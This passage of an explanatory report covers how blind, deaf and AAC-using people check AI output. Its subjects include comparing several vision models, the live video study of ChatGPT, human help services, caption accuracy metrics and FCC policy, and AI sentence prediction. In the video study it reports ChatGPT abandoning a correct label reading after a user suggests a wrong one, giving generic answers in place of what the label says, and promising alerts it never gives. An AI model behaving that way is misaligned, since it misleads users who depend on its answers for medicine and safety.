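| False claims correctly flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Unverifiable claims correctly flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged only seven false claims in 45 attempts when they had a single description, yet they rated the descriptions 5.78 out of 7 for reliability. They flagged nine times as many with the merged version.

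Some of that improvement arose because nine descriptions normally contain more false claims than one, so participants had more errors to find. The counts also don't show how many false claims they missed. But the extra errors are unlikely to explain the whole increase, because participants gave inconsistency as their reason for 112 of the 118 claims they flagged with the merged version, and a single description is rarely inconsistent with itself.

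Relying on inconsistency also caused false alarms. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. Models' descriptions of a crowded picture include different details, so a claim that appears once isn't necessarily wrong. Mistaken flags rose from 5 with the single version to 13 with the merged version, although they fell from 21% to 11% of all flags.

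The drop in perceived reliability was appropriate here because the researchers had chosen difficult images. For a clear photo of a soup tin, the same drop might lead people to check answers that were already right, but the study didn't test this.

Of the 15 participants, 14 preferred some form of the comparison to a single description, and 11 ranked the summary first. Most found the list of nine descriptions exhausting because they had to remember each one while listening to the next. The summary avoids that problem, but a model has to write it and may introduce further errors.

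Disagreement between models is especially useful when it concerns something the user can check. One participant heard one model describe a medicine bottle as square and another describe it as round. He said that if he were holding the bottle, he would know which was right and would then be biased against the model that got it wrong. If the models disagreed about the dose, he could not settle it by touch, but he would know that he needed help.

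### Why agreement between models is weak proof

In the product photo test, three models gave the same wrong name to a pack of Sprite Zero. The more often models make the same mistakes, the less their agreement helps a user confirm an answer.

Suppose that two models each give a false answer to 22% of questions, the rate found for GPT-4o in the diary study. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer half the time. We can then work out how often an agreed answer is wrong:

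wrong share = same wrong answer ÷ (both right + same wrong answer)

If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 0.22 × 0.22 = 4.84% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, or 2.42%. Both are right on 0.78 × 0.78 = 60.84%. The share of matching answers that are wrong is therefore 2.42 ÷ (2.42 + 60.84), or about 4%.

But errors are unlikely to be independent when both models receive the same blurred photo. Suppose instead that the second model also errs on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong. Both are then wrong on 13.2% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 6.6%. Both are right on 69.2%, so they agree on 75.8% of questions, and the share of matching answers that are wrong rises to 6.6 ÷ 75.8, or about 9%. The table shows the counts for 1,000 questions.

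| Result per 1,000 questions | Independent errors | 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 608 | 692 |
| Same wrong answer | 24 | 66 |
| Different answers | 367 | 242 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 3.8% | 8.7% |

The 60% and the half are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. Agreement still cuts the risk from 22% to about 9%, but the user would be wrong to treat the two models' answers as independent. The overlap also makes the models agree more often, so she hears more confirmations, though each one is weaker evidence.

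Agreement between models is even less reliable on harder questions. In the diary study, 46% of GPT-4o's answers to text and graphics questions were false. If two models had that error rate, about 27% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong, even if they made errors independently. A user comparing two apps might accept that risk for a recipe, but for a prescription she would do better to ask someone who can see the label.

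### Live video chat with ChatGPT

Live video lets a user talk to a model while pointing the camera at things, which makes it the nearest AI equivalent of a call with a sighted helper. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, tested the video mode that OpenAI released in December 2024. Eight blind or low-vision people used it to identify objects and find their way around unfamiliar places. Two researchers accompanied them and stepped in when necessary for safety.

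ChatGPT did well when the camera showed a clear, still label. One participant held up three chocolate bars and asked which had the most cocoa, and ChatGPT correctly read 70%, 55% and 65%. It helped another participant tilt a label away from the light to reduce glare. Such guidance is an advantage over photo apps, which can leave a blind user to guess what is wrong with the picture.

When the relevant text wasn't visible, the tool often gave a general answer. A participant who asked about the calories in a carton of juice heard that such drinks typically contain 150 to 170 per serving, but the cartons in the test had 35 or 100. Another participant asked for the ingredients printed on two spice bottles and got a list of what such seasonings usually contain.

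ChatGPT also changed a correct answer when a user suggested a wrong one. A participant was holding two bottles of ruby grapefruit spray, which it identified correctly until she asked, "Are you sure it's not peppermint citrus?" When she then asked what the label said, it still answered peppermint citrus. This makes "Are you sure?" a poor check. It is safer to ask what the label says without suggesting an answer, preferably in a new conversation.

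Participants had more trouble when they were moving. One asked ChatGPT to tell him when a bottle's main label came into view. It said it would, but it gave no alert while he rotated the bottle through a full turn. Another asked eighteen times whether ChatGPT could see an umbrella before it found one. ChatGPT's directions were mostly wrong or unclear, and it once reported a nonexistent staircase behind a participant. The app displayed a warning against using it for live navigation or health and safety decisions, but the message disappeared quickly and screen reader users couldn't access it.

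When ChatGPT could not help, it sometimes told people to read the label themselves. It advised one participant to check a sign or "ask someone nearby". She thought this could make a blind person feel dismissed. The advice also left her to find that person on her own, whereas a proper handover would have connected her to someone.

The study was small, and the models behind ChatGPT have changed since, so some of these errors may now be less common. They are still useful test cases for newer systems, especially the one involving the bottle of spray, because a friendly conversation can hide that the model's answers are no longer based on the label.

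### How users reach a volunteer or an interpreter

Users of the Be My Eyes app can chat with Be My AI, call a volunteer or contact a company representative. Be My Eyes describes the service as free and available at all hours, and suggests calling a volunteer when Be My AI can't answer a question. But a user who has heard a confident wrong answer may see no reason to call.

According to Be My Eyes' *Calling a volunteer FAQ*, the app notifies a batch of volunteers when a user calls and tries another batch if nobody answers. It looks first for someone who speaks the user's primary language, then for someone who speaks their secondary language if they have added one. The connection may be instant or take several seconds or more. Volunteers need no training and can help with almost anything within the terms of use. Be My Eyes' *Call a sighted volunteer* says there is no limit on how often users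 may ask for help.

A volunteer can read out an error message on a phone, but a specialist is more likely to know what to do about it. In August 2026, Be My Eyes (2026) announced that customers of the US mobile phone provider Tracfone could use the app to reach trained specialists by live video. Users can also call volunteers through smart glasses, as Meta's *How to call a volunteer using Be My Eyes on AI glasses* explains. This leaves both hands free to turn a bottle or hold a letter flat, but the feature currently works only in English and in supported countries.

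Aira lets users reach one of its trained interpreters at any time without a reservation. Its AI tool, Access AI, describes a photo and then offers to have an interpreter verify the description. According to AppleVis' *Access AI from AIRA Explorer*, a post on a forum for blind users of Apple products, the interpreter either replies "OK" or sends back a revised description. Aira's *In Case You Missed It* announced that the company had made Access AI free to all its users.

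Having an interpreter compare the AI's answer with the photo is closer to verification than making a new call. It also works well for errors the AI states confidently, since the user can request a check even when the AI has expressed no doubt. One possible weakness is automation bias. An interpreter who reads a fluent description before looking closely at the photo may approve a wrong digit, whereas a person who reads the label without hearing the AI's answer gives a more independent opinion. For an important number, a user might therefore ask "What does it say?" rather than "Does it say 10 milligrams?"

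In Semafor's *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026), an Aira manager explains that interpreters can turn to AI when a caller asks about something the interpreter doesn't know. This is relatively safe when the interpreter can compare the answer with the video. But if the caller asks about an unfamiliar appliance, the interpreter may be no better able to check the answer than the caller.

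Aira's chief executive says the company has no plans to replace its few hundred interpreters because some tasks, such as working out how many stairs are left in a staircase, are still too difficult for AI. He also says qualified interpreters are still hard to find, so AI may help Aira answer more calls without removing the need for people.

### What it costs to ask a person

Asking a person takes time, even if a volunteer answers immediately. The user has to explain what she wants and aim the camera, and she may have to start again if the volunteer misunderstands.

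Professional help may also cost money. In January 2026, Aira advertised one free five-minute call a day, along with free minutes in some shops and other promotions. Beyond that, users need a paid plan. Chang and colleagues gave $65 a month as an example price for professional services such as Aira. Semafor reports that Aira intends to lower its prices because AI is cheaper than human interpreters.

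One of Aira's promotions offers free minutes to people who let the company collect data for building AI, so users can pay less for human help by giving up some privacy.

Human help also carries privacy risks, because a person sees whatever the camera shows. In the AFB survey, users of AI descriptions said whether they would rather have an AI or a human read them sensitive text. Hanuschock and Silverman found that 60% preferred AI if the tool did not save or share the images. Only 17% of disabled users and 28% of nondisabled users preferred AI if the tool shared the images with a tech company.

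These answers suggest that many people object less to AI than to losing control of their documents. They also undermine the assumption, mentioned by Hanuschock and Silverman, that disabled people will give up privacy for access. For some letters, a tool that processes images on the phone or deletes them immediately could be a better choice than a human reader, even if it makes a few more mistakes.

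Relying on another person also reduces the user's independence. MacLeod's participant who checked photos with her daughter said that, after all these years, the daughter had started to groan when she asked. Be My Eyes tries to reduce this burden by telling users that volunteers answer only when they are available and want to help. But a user may still prefer not to need anyone, and she doesn't have to justify that preference. It matters, along with the fee and the wait, in deciding whether to ask a person.

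### When to ask

A simple rule can bring these considerations together. Ask a person when:

(AI error rate − human error rate) × chance the user misses the error × harm > cost of asking

The rule works only if the harm and the cost are in the same unit, such as minutes of trouble the user would accept. The figures in the next two examples are illustrative assumptions, even where they resemble results from the studies.

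Suppose an AI app misreads 22% of the restaurant menu items a user asks about, a volunteer would misread 2%, and the user would miss half of the errors. If getting the wrong dish is as annoying as losing ten minutes, the expected benefit of calling the volunteer is 0.20 × 0.5 × 10, or one minute. The call might take three minutes, so the user should probably rely on the app.

That changes if she has a severe nut allergy, because a mistake could do far more harm. The best person to ask is the waiter, who can find out what is in the food as well as what is on the menu. But if the menu is in Japanese and the volunteer reads only English, the volunteer may make more errors than the AI, and calling them would be pointless.

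Suppose a much better AI misreads the dose on a medicine label only 3% of the time, against 1% for a person, and the user misses 90% of the errors because a wrong dose is so hard to notice. If the harm is equivalent to a week of illness, or about 10,000 minutes, the expected benefit of calling a person is 0.02 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 180 minutes, so a five-minute call is easily worth it. With the other figures unchanged, the call would stop being worthwhile only if the AI made no more than about one extra error per 1,800 readings compared with a person.

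The calculation assumes that the user is equally likely to miss a human error and an AI error. If a person is more likely than the AI to hesitate or admit that the print is too small, the case for asking a person is slightly stronger. The best person to ask may be a pharmacist, who can check the dose against both the label and the prescription.

Users can't know a description tool's exact error rates, and they may overestimate their ability to spot mistakes. The tool can't determine its error rate for a particular photo either, but it can often detect that a question is about medicine, allergies or money. For those questions, it could offer to connect the user to a person even when it also gives an answer.

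## When do automatic captions still need a human captioner?

Automatic captions still need a human captioner when the software can't handle a voice, a noisy line or specialist vocabulary, or when a small mistake could change what the reader does next. The second case is harder to spot because a wrong caption can still read naturally. Much of the evidence comes from captioned phone calls in the United States, where regulators, deaf organisations and caption companies have argued over the question since 2018.

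### Three ways to caption speech

The cheapest method is automatic speech recognition (ASR) alone, with nobody listening in.

A trained stenographer can also do the whole job by typing what she hears, without speech recognition. Americans often call this CART, short for Communication Access Realtime Translation.

A person and software can also work together. A respeaker listens to the speaker and repeats the words into a speech recognition program trained on the respeaker's voice, so the program doesn't have to recognize a voice it wasn't trained on over a bad line. Alternatively, the software captions the speaker directly and a person corrects its mistakes. On US captioned calls, a communications assistant does this work. Before 2020, assistants captioned all internet-based calls of this kind, usually by respeaking.

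The FCC argued in *IP CTS Modernization and Reform* (2018) that ASR alone is the fastest method and comes closer to simultaneous captions than an assistant can, though it gave no measured delays. Speed matters on the phone because the other person expects a reply within the usual pause. Some people would still trade speed for accuracy. One D/HH participant in the AFB survey told Hanuschock and Silverman that slower captions would be fine if they were better.

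A human assistant can correct automatic captions without delaying their first appearance, but the user may reply before the correction arrives. A standard delay figure may not include the wait for that correction. In 2023, the research organisation MITRE set up a working group of deaf organisations, caption companies and researchers. The group's report, *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024), proposes timing each word from when the user hears it to when its caption first appears, even if that caption is wrong. Testers record corrections separately. A service could therefore score well on delay while leaving a wrong medicine dose on the screen for several seconds.

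In *TRS Fund Support for internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024), the FCC reported that captioning phone calls cost companies an average of $0.60 a minute with automatic speech recognition alone and $1.04 with a human assistant in 2023. The companies expected those costs to rise to $0.65 and $1.32 in 2024. Stenographers cost more than other assistants. Callers don't pay for either method because a federal fund covers both with contributions from phone companies.

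ASR also lets people make calls without a human captioner listening, which many people will want when they call a doctor or argue with a relative. The company's software still processes the call, so the FCC asks companies applying to use ASR how they will keep calls confidential. Automatic captions can also continue when a storm closes a call centre.

People and software also make different mistakes. Software has trouble with unfamiliar accents, background voices and jargon. A captioner who falls behind may shorten a sentence or leave part of it out. In respeaking, the assistant can mishear the caller, and the software can then transcribe the assistant's words incorrectly.

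### Word error rate

The usual measure of caption accuracy is the word error rate. A scorer compares the captions with a correct transcript and counts the words that the captions replaced, left out or added:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

A lower word error rate is better. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. If someone says "Hello" and the caption reads "Hi Ho", the caption has one substitution and one insertion for a single spoken word, so the rate is 200%.

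The word error rate formula weights every error equally. MITRE gives the example "I am not allergic to penicillin", which has six words. Omitting either "am" or "not" gives an error rate of 17%, but only omitting "not" reverses the meaning.

A low error rate can hide a dangerous mistake, especially in a long call. Suppose a nurse speaks 1,000 words, and the software's only mistake is to drop the "not" from "do not take this with alcohol". The error rate is 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1%, which looks excellent. A call of the same length with 50 harmless slips, such as "hour" for "hours", would score 5%, although the reader would understand all of it. One caption user in the AFB survey wrote that a single skipped word had almost killed their dog.

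The scoring rules in the MITRE report give numbers no special weight. They treat a whole phone number as one word, so a wrong digit counts against a service no more than a missing plural does.

A person and a program with the same word error rate may not be equally safe, because they make different kinds of mistakes and the rate doesn't distinguish harmless errors from serious ones. MITRE's working group points out that averaging over many calls reduces this weakness, which is true when the services being compared make the same mixture of harmless and serious errors.

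### Measures that weigh errors by their effect

Several measures are meant to account for how an error affects meaning. One of them, VIME, classifies errors as visible, invisible, minor or essential. The examples below apply its definitions to medical calls.

| Category | Effect on the reader | Spoken words | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Little or none | I am not allergic to penicillin | I not allergic to penicillin |
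| Visible | Confusion that draws attention to the caption | I am not allergic to penicillin | I am not a leg to pencil in |
| Invisible | A changed meaning in a normal sentence | I am not allergic to penicillin | I am allergic to penicillin |
| Essential | A wrong name, number, date or amount that looks right | Take fifty milligrams | Take fifteen milligrams |

VIME is useful because it separates the errors a reader can notice from those she can't. Visible errors waste time, but she knows to ask again. Errors that are both invisible and essential give no sign that anything is wrong, like a misread digit in a photo description. VIME doesn't set a weight for each category, so it can't produce a single score until somebody decides how many minor errors equal a serious one, such as a wrong dose.

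The NER model, which broadcasters use for live subtitles, does set weights. It deducts a quarter of a point for a minor error, half for a standard one and a full point for a serious one:

NER score = (words − edition errors − recognition errors) ÷ words

An edition error is information the captioner left out or abbreviated, and a recognition error is a wrong word. These weights are too close together to solve the problem of the lost "not". The nurse's call, with its dangerous error, would lose one point in 1,000 and score 99.9%, still higher than the call with 50 harmless slips, which would lose 12.5 points and score 98.75%. A serious error counts four times as much as a minor one, and it would have to count more than 50 times as much to reverse that order.

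Automatic-Caption Evaluation (ACE), from the Rochester Institute of Technology, uses a language model to weigh caption errors. It estimates how easily a reader could predict the missing word from its context, and how far the caption's meaning is from the original, so losing "not" counts as a worse error than losing "am". In a study with deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, ACE predicted their ratings of how useful captions were better than word error rate did. MITRE also reports early research in which the two measures gave closely related results, so it's unclear how often the choice between them would change a decision.

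For specialist calls, a scorer can calculate a keyword error rate, which counts only the words that matter most, such as drug names. Choosing those words for each subject takes considerable work, and may add little to an overall comparison. According to the working group, word error rate is a good enough substitute when errors are below roughly 25%.

The working group recommended word error rate for now because it is cheap, easy to explain and consistent between scorers. Human judges may disagree about how serious an error is, and paying them to mark hundreds of calls is expensive. The Global Alliance of Speech-to-Text Captioning objected to relying on word error rate alone. Eight members of the group approved its statement, including representatives of three national deaf and hard-of-hearing organisations.

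Both sides have a point, so testers could publish the word error rate together with the number of invisible and essential errors per 1,000 words. Counting those errors would take more work than computing an automatic score, but judges would only need to mark a sample of the calls, and caption users would learn much more from the count than from the word error rate.

### Difficult voices and technical words

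An average accuracy figure also doesn't show which callers get the errors. TLPC, a University of Colorado law clinic that represents three deaf and hard-of-hearing organisations, quotes figures from two caption companies in its *Reply Comments of Accessibility Organizations* (2024). ClearCaptions reported 95% accuracy on 89% of the ASR calls it evaluated in June 2021, and Nagish reported an average of 95% in laboratory tests. TLPC compares such averages to the average depth of a sea, because a ship can run aground even in a sea that averages a mile deep.

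An average error rate can hide calls with far more errors. If software gets 3% of the words wrong in 90 calls and 23% wrong in another 10, its average is 5%, assuming all the calls are equally long. Someone whose mother has a strong accent may get the 23% error rate on every call with her. ClearCaptions' own figure suggests that errors are unevenly spread, since about one call in nine apparently fell short of 95% accuracy.

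On a captioned call, the user normally speaks for herself and reads what the other person says, so the software has to transcribe whoever she is calling. That might be a deaf friend, a colleague with a regional accent or a husband with dysarthria (slurred or weak speech caused by poor control of the speech muscles). TLPC argues that automatic speech recognition does worse with people whose speech diverges from standard American English and people with some medical conditions, because companies train it mostly on standard speech. It adds that these people are more likely to live or work in noisy places, which lowers accuracy further.

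Caption companies largely accept that some calls still need a human captioner. ClearCaptions opposed the rule TLPC wanted, but it agreed that calls with dialects, accents, noise or non-standard speech "should be transferred" to human assistants. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's weaknesses, so this admission is better evidence than a rival's complaint.

The size of the difference is less certain. Neither company's figure separates deaf, dysarthric or accented speakers from other callers, and both figures are at least two years old. Speech recognition has improved quickly, so old error rates may overstate the current problem. But a lower average error rate wouldn't show that recognition had improved as much for the worst-served callers as for everyone else.

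Caption users describe the same weaknesses. In the AFB survey, one participant always had to edit YouTube's captions because the software didn't recognise technical jargon or acronyms. Another called AI captions "horrible" at transcribing speech from some AAC devices. A third used captions on video calls with a nearly deaf grandmother. They worked poorly when the grandmother's roommate had the television on, and the software often failed to recognise the grandmother's words, perhaps because of her age or southern accent. Hanuschock and Silverman also report that D/HH participants wanted to give the software context to help it identify unclear words.

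Context could help a great deal with technical vocabulary. A lecturer can give a list of names and terms in advance to a human captioner or to software that accepts one. Such lists can't help much with an unexpected call from a hospital, which leaves no time to prepare one.

To compare captioning services fairly, MITRE's working group proposed playing the same unscripted recordings through each one over real phone connections. The recordings would include elderly speakers, children under eight, people with deaf accents, background noise, and medical or legal vocabulary. Emergency calls are rare, but the test would include extra ones because they matter so much. The recordings must be new to the companies, which could otherwise tune their software to them.

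The same recordings should also go to human captioners. A captioner may never have heard the name of a drug, and people, like programs, can fail to understand an unfamiliar accent. The working group agreed unanimously that any quality threshold should apply to both human and automatic captions.

### What caption users think of human captions

In the AFB survey, 64% of the 842 caption users in the analysis rated human captions better than AI captions, 22% rated the two equally good, and 14% rated AI captions better. The preference for human captions was slightly stronger among disabled users (67%) than nondisabled users (60%).

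These results provide little evidence about D/HH people. They made up only about 6% of the sample, and the disabled group combines them with far more hearing people who have other disabilities. The D/HH participants could have felt quite differently without changing the overall result much.

The survey also asked for opinions about captions in general and didn't have people compare two captions of the same speech. The most common use was captions on recorded videos, where a human captioner can pause, look up a name and fix mistakes before anyone sees the captions. A live captioner can't do this. The 64% is therefore good evidence that people value careful human captions, but weaker evidence that a live captioner would beat current software on a phone call.

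### How software took over US captioned calls

The official name for these calls is Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service, or IP CTS. US law requires the FCC to make phone service for people with hearing or speech disabilities "functionally equivalent" to ordinary phone service, in the most efficient way. Those aims can conflict when the cheaper method makes more mistakes.

In June 2018, the FCC ruled that captions produced by automatic speech recognition (ASR) without a communications assistant could count as a relay service, so companies could claim payment for them. It gave speed, cost and privacy as reasons, and said that accuracy had improved enough to make ASR a viable alternative. Companies could choose software alone, an assistant with software, or a stenographer, and the FCC would check that each applicant met its minimum standards.

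This safeguard's weakness was that nobody had agreed on how to measure caption quality. Six years later, MITRE's working group found that there were still no standards for caption accuracy or delay on these calls. TLPC also complains that the FCC made the ruling without its usual public comment procedure and relied on a single flawed study.

The share of captioned minutes handled by automatic speech recognition (ASR) rose from about 15% in July 2021, when a new payment rate took effect, to 85% by December 2023. The rate was $1.30 a minute with or without a human assistant, so companies earned far more without one.

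In July 2024, the FCC introduced separate rates to reduce this incentive. The table compares the payments with the FCC's estimates of average cost for 2023–24, which were $0.63 a minute for automatic captions and $1.23 for assisted ones. It uses the same costs throughout, so the later figures are approximate.

| Period | Left after costs, automatic | Left after costs, assisted | Extra from automatic captions |
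|---|---|---|---|
| Single rate of $1.30 | $0.67 | $0.07 | $0.60 |
| First new rates ($1.17 and $1.35) | $0.54 | $0.12 | $0.42 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 ($1.05 and $1.40) | $0.42 | $0.17 | $0.25 |

The automatic rate fell again in July 2026, to $0.95 a minute, and will stay there until June 2029 unless the FCC changes its plan. At the same costs, that still leaves companies about $0.32 a minute. The FCC thought it highly unlikely that companies would earn less per minute from automatic captions than from assisted ones. The new rates have therefore weakened but not removed the incentive to leave out human captioners.

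For the company to earn the higher rate, the rule also requires an assistant to give one call her full attention while she respeaks, types or corrects. An employee who watches several calls at once doesn't count, nor does one who reads the captions without fixing them. This is a sensible test of human oversight because the company can't charge the higher rate for someone who is merely present.

Paying companies a higher rate for calls handled by human assistants creates the opposite risk. The FCC worried that a company might hire assistants with little training and steer callers to them just to collect that rate. It asked for more information on how companies hire, train and supervise assistants, and reserved the right to change the rates if the added assistants didn't make captions more accurate. It also offered a supplement for minutes handled by assistants who earned at least $17.20 an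 hour.

### Should callers have a right to a person?

Separate rates make it easier for a company to offer an assistant, but they don't give callers the right to one. TDIforAccess, the National Association of the Deaf and the Hearing Loss Association of America had asked the FCC for that right on 31 May 2024, two months before the new rates. The three consumer groups wanted callers to be able to choose an assistant at the start of a call or switch to one when ASR failed. They also asked the FCC to set quality measures, and to stop approving companies that use only ASR until it had made the new rule.

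Their best argument is that a caller can't change companies in the middle of a call. Switching to a better service next month doesn't help someone who is losing track of what a surgeon is saying now. TLPC also points to prisons and emergency shelters, where callers may have to use whichever service the institution has picked.

Communications Daily's *IP CTS Providers Disagree on Need for Communications Assistant Mandate Request* reports that Ultratec and CapTel, CaptionCall, and Hamilton Relay supported a human option, saying that automatic speech recognition still failed on some real calls, especially those with unfamiliar accents or speech patterns. ClearCaptions and Nagish opposed it. ClearCaptions said that a choice of methods could confuse users and that the groups hadn't shown that all customers wanted a choice. Nagish said that more users were choosing automatic services and that human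 assistants also make mistakes.

Both sides had money at stake. Hamilton and CaptionCall already employed assistants, and CaptionCall offered to look into selling its assistants' services to rivals. Nagish was not among the four companies approved to provide assisted captions, and it objected to the cost of setting up call centres. ClearCaptions did have assistants, but it used its own software to determine when to bring one in.

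Usage figures partly support both sides. The FCC found that people increasingly chose ASR when a company let them choose. But it also found that human assistants handled a substantially larger share of minutes at those companies than at companies that chose for their customers. The 85% share for automatic calls therefore partly reflects companies' decisions, although their customers may also have differed.

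The cost of a right to switch might be modest. The FCC estimates that a minute of captioning costs $1.23 with an assistant and $0.63 with ASR alone. If the right raised the assisted share from 15% to 25% of all minutes, the average cost per minute would rise by $0.06, from $0.72 to $0.78. This calculation leaves out the cost of keeping assistants ready for sudden requests. The 25% is an assumption, but TLPC expects most people to keep using ASR where it works well.

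TLPC says that users are in the best position to tell when automatic speech recognition is failing. They can spot obvious errors and switch to a human captioner, but a caller who reads a wrong dose, such as "fifteen milligrams", in an otherwise normal sentence has no reason to switch. ClearCaptions' approach can bring in a captioner before the caller notices a problem, but it depends on software predicting when its captions will be poor. A good service would use both approaches, letting callers switch whenever they want and offering a captioner when the sound is poor.

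Neither would reliably catch a clear but wrong number, so callers should check important ones with the person who said them. The user can say "fifteen, one five?" and the pharmacist can answer "no, five zero". Asking for separate digits is safer than asking for the number again, because the software could confuse "fifteen" and "fifty" twice. This check takes seconds and doesn't require an assistant, but it isn't possible with a photo of a medicine label. It also won't work with a recorded message, and it is difficult in a lecture or with a speaker whose words the software rarely transcribes correctly, so an assistant is most valuable in those last three cases.

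The consumer groups also objected to Global Caption's application. TDI's *FCC Filing Application of Global Caption Inc* describes the company's plan as an ASR-only service and urges the FCC to examine it carefully. The FCC gave the company conditional approval for calls from prisons and, in *Extension of Conditional Certification of Global Caption, Inc* (2026), extended that approval to June 2027. The option of a human captioner would matter especially in prisons, because a prisoner who gets poor captions may have no other service available.

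### The 2026 proposal on IP Relay

The same question now also applies to IP Relay, a service for people who type their side of a phone call. Traditionally, a communications assistant reads the typed words aloud and types the spoken reply. Some newly approved companies instead use text-to-speech software to read the words and automatic speech recognition to transcribe the reply, with no assistant on the call.

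In January 2026, the FCC proposed new rules for these services, published in the Federal Register (2026) in March. It asked whether it should act to stop human-assisted IP Relay from disappearing. It could require every IP Relay service to offer a human-assisted option, or rely on the present market, where people can choose between automatic and assisted services, sometimes from different companies. The FCC also asked whether some groups of customers need a human assistant, and whether the technology now works well enough even in difficult cases.

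Much of the proposal is about money. Companies received $2.197 a minute for IP Relay at the time, more than twice the $1.05 for automatic captions. Some apps offer both services, and the FCC feared that a company might bill captioning alone at the IP Relay rate. It asked whether companies should have to prove that the caller had used text-to-speech.

The proposal focuses less on the incentive to drop human assistants. Fully automatic companies can claim the same IP Relay rate as companies that employ people, as they could for captioned calls before 2024. Under that single rate, the automatic share of captioned calls rose from 15% to 85% in about two and a half years. If automation is also much cheaper in IP Relay, callers may soon lose the choice of a human assistant. The FCC could reduce that risk by setting separate rates, but only requiring a human option would guarantee that callers could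 reach a person during a call.

The period for public replies ended on 18 May 2026. The FCC's next relay order, *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), came out on 25 August and only removed a requirement to support an obsolete text format. By then, the FCC had apparently not decided the IP Relay question or the 2024 petition, so whether callers could reach a person still depended on their company's policy.

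## Who checks AI that speaks, signs or simplifies text for a disabled person?

The disabled person who uses AI-generated speech is the best person to check it, because she knows what she meant. Sign language translation is harder to check, since the deaf person and the hearing person may each understand only one of the two languages. People who read a simplified text can say whether it is clear, but they usually can't tell what the AI left out.

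### How a few letters become a sentence

People who use AAC devices have a lot to gain from AI because composing a message can take them a long time. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of over 150 words a minute for ordinary speech and as low as 2 for some text-based AAC.

Word prediction on older devices relies on the last few words. A large language model can also use what both people said earlier, so it can often propose a whole sentence from very little typing. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication*, describe a Google system called SpeakFaster that starts from the first letter of each word:

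1. The user types the initials of a sentence, such as "ishpitb" for "I saw him play in the bedroom".
2. A language model combines the letters with the conversation so far and proposes the five most likely sentences.
3. If one of them is right, the user selects the speaker button beside it and the device says it aloud.
4. If none is right, she can spell out part of a word, such as "bedr", to narrow the options. If only one word is wrong, such as "backyard" for "bedroom", she can select it and see other words that start with the same letter.
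5. If that fails too, she types the word in full.

In simulated conversations, the initials alone were enough for about two-thirds of short sentences. Without the earlier conversation, that share fell by about half.

The speaker button is a checkpoint, because the device stays silent until the user has chosen a sentence.

### A sentence the user did not mean

Suppose a nurse asks a woman in hospital about her discharge. She is afraid to leave and types "idwtgh" for "I don't want to go home". The model could also propose "I do want to go home", which has the same initials. Both sentences are good English and answer the nurse's question. If she selects the wrong one, or if the device speaks its top suggestion automatically, the nurse hears a clear request to go home and has no reason to ask again.

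Only the woman knows which sentence is right, and she has to notice a three-character difference, which is easy to miss when she is tired or in a hurry. A device could detect when two of its suggestions contradict each other and prompt her to spell out the word that differs.

Typing only initials can save time even though the user has to check the suggestions. One SpeakFaster tester typed with his eyes and needed about four seconds per key. At that speed, the full sentence would take him 92 seconds without word prediction, and the six initials would take 24. Choosing from the suggestions took him an average of 13 seconds in scripted conversations and 21 in unscripted ones. Even if choosing took 21 seconds, he would finish in 45 seconds, about half as long as typing the full sentence.

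### How much faster AAC users become

Cai and colleagues tested SpeakFaster with two men who had ALS, a disease that destroys muscle control. Neither could speak, and both were experienced at typing with their eyes.

*I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) studied one person, lead author Tobias Weinberg, who has used AAC full-time for over a decade and types on his phone. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on seven months of his messages, and he then used its suggestions in daily life from June to August 2025.

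| Study | User and setting | Words a minute without the AI | Words a minute with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | First man, scripted conversation | 4.05 | 6.54 |
| Cai and colleagues | First man, unscripted conversation | 4.37 | 6.38 |
| Cai and colleagues | Second man, everyday typing against test conversations | 8.1 | 10.4 |
| Weinberg and colleagues | Weinberg, everyday conversation | 31.4 | 41.7 |

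The first man's gain in unscripted conversation could be due to chance. The second man's result compares 27 test phrases with six months of ordinary typing, so the conversations themselves may explain some of the difference. Weinberg's speed varied widely from message to message, and his team calls the improvement marginal.

People gain most when each keystroke takes a lot of time or effort. Cai and colleagues also tried SpeakFaster with 19 people without disabilities who typed on phones, and they were no faster overall. They could type a letter in about half a second, so reading the suggestions took up the time they saved by typing less.

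### Approving a sentence and writing one

The app showed each suggestion in grey after Weinberg's own text and let him accept it up to any word. He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages (2.3%), and most often took a single word. In diary entries, he rated his control over how the app represented his voice at 3.94 out of 5.

Even so, he sometimes said things he had not planned. When he was describing a research project, the model added "and later analyzed the themes in the responses", which he accepted because it was accurate. Over the three months, he also noticed suggestions pulling conversations towards familiar topics and phrases.

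*The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023) describes a change from typing one's own phrases to prompting an AI and selecting from what it generates. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Kane et al., 2026) cites evidence that AI writing help can shift a text's meaning towards more conventional views. Users of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) can easily reject a false sentence, but it is harder to reject a true one that differs from what they would have said, especially when typing their own would take another minute.

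It is difficult to measure how well a message matches what the user intended, because researchers can't see the intention. Frisch and colleagues suggest recording when people accept a suggestion that is close enough and when they feel they have to edit it. Users could later review their own logs and rate how well each message matched their intention. The researchers also point out that tired users may accept longer suggestions, so some testing should take place at the end of the day.

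Some users willingly give up control for speed. *Why So Serious?* (2024), an earlier study led by Weinberg, tested four interfaces with five AAC users. Each interface used OpenAI's GPT to help people make jokes during a conversation. The one that let users choose which part of the conversation to joke about matched their intentions best. However, of the four people who tried the most automatic interface, which proposed a joke from the last few sentences, three rated it effective and one was neutral. Another interface spoke a joke as soon as the user clicked on it and didn't allow editing.

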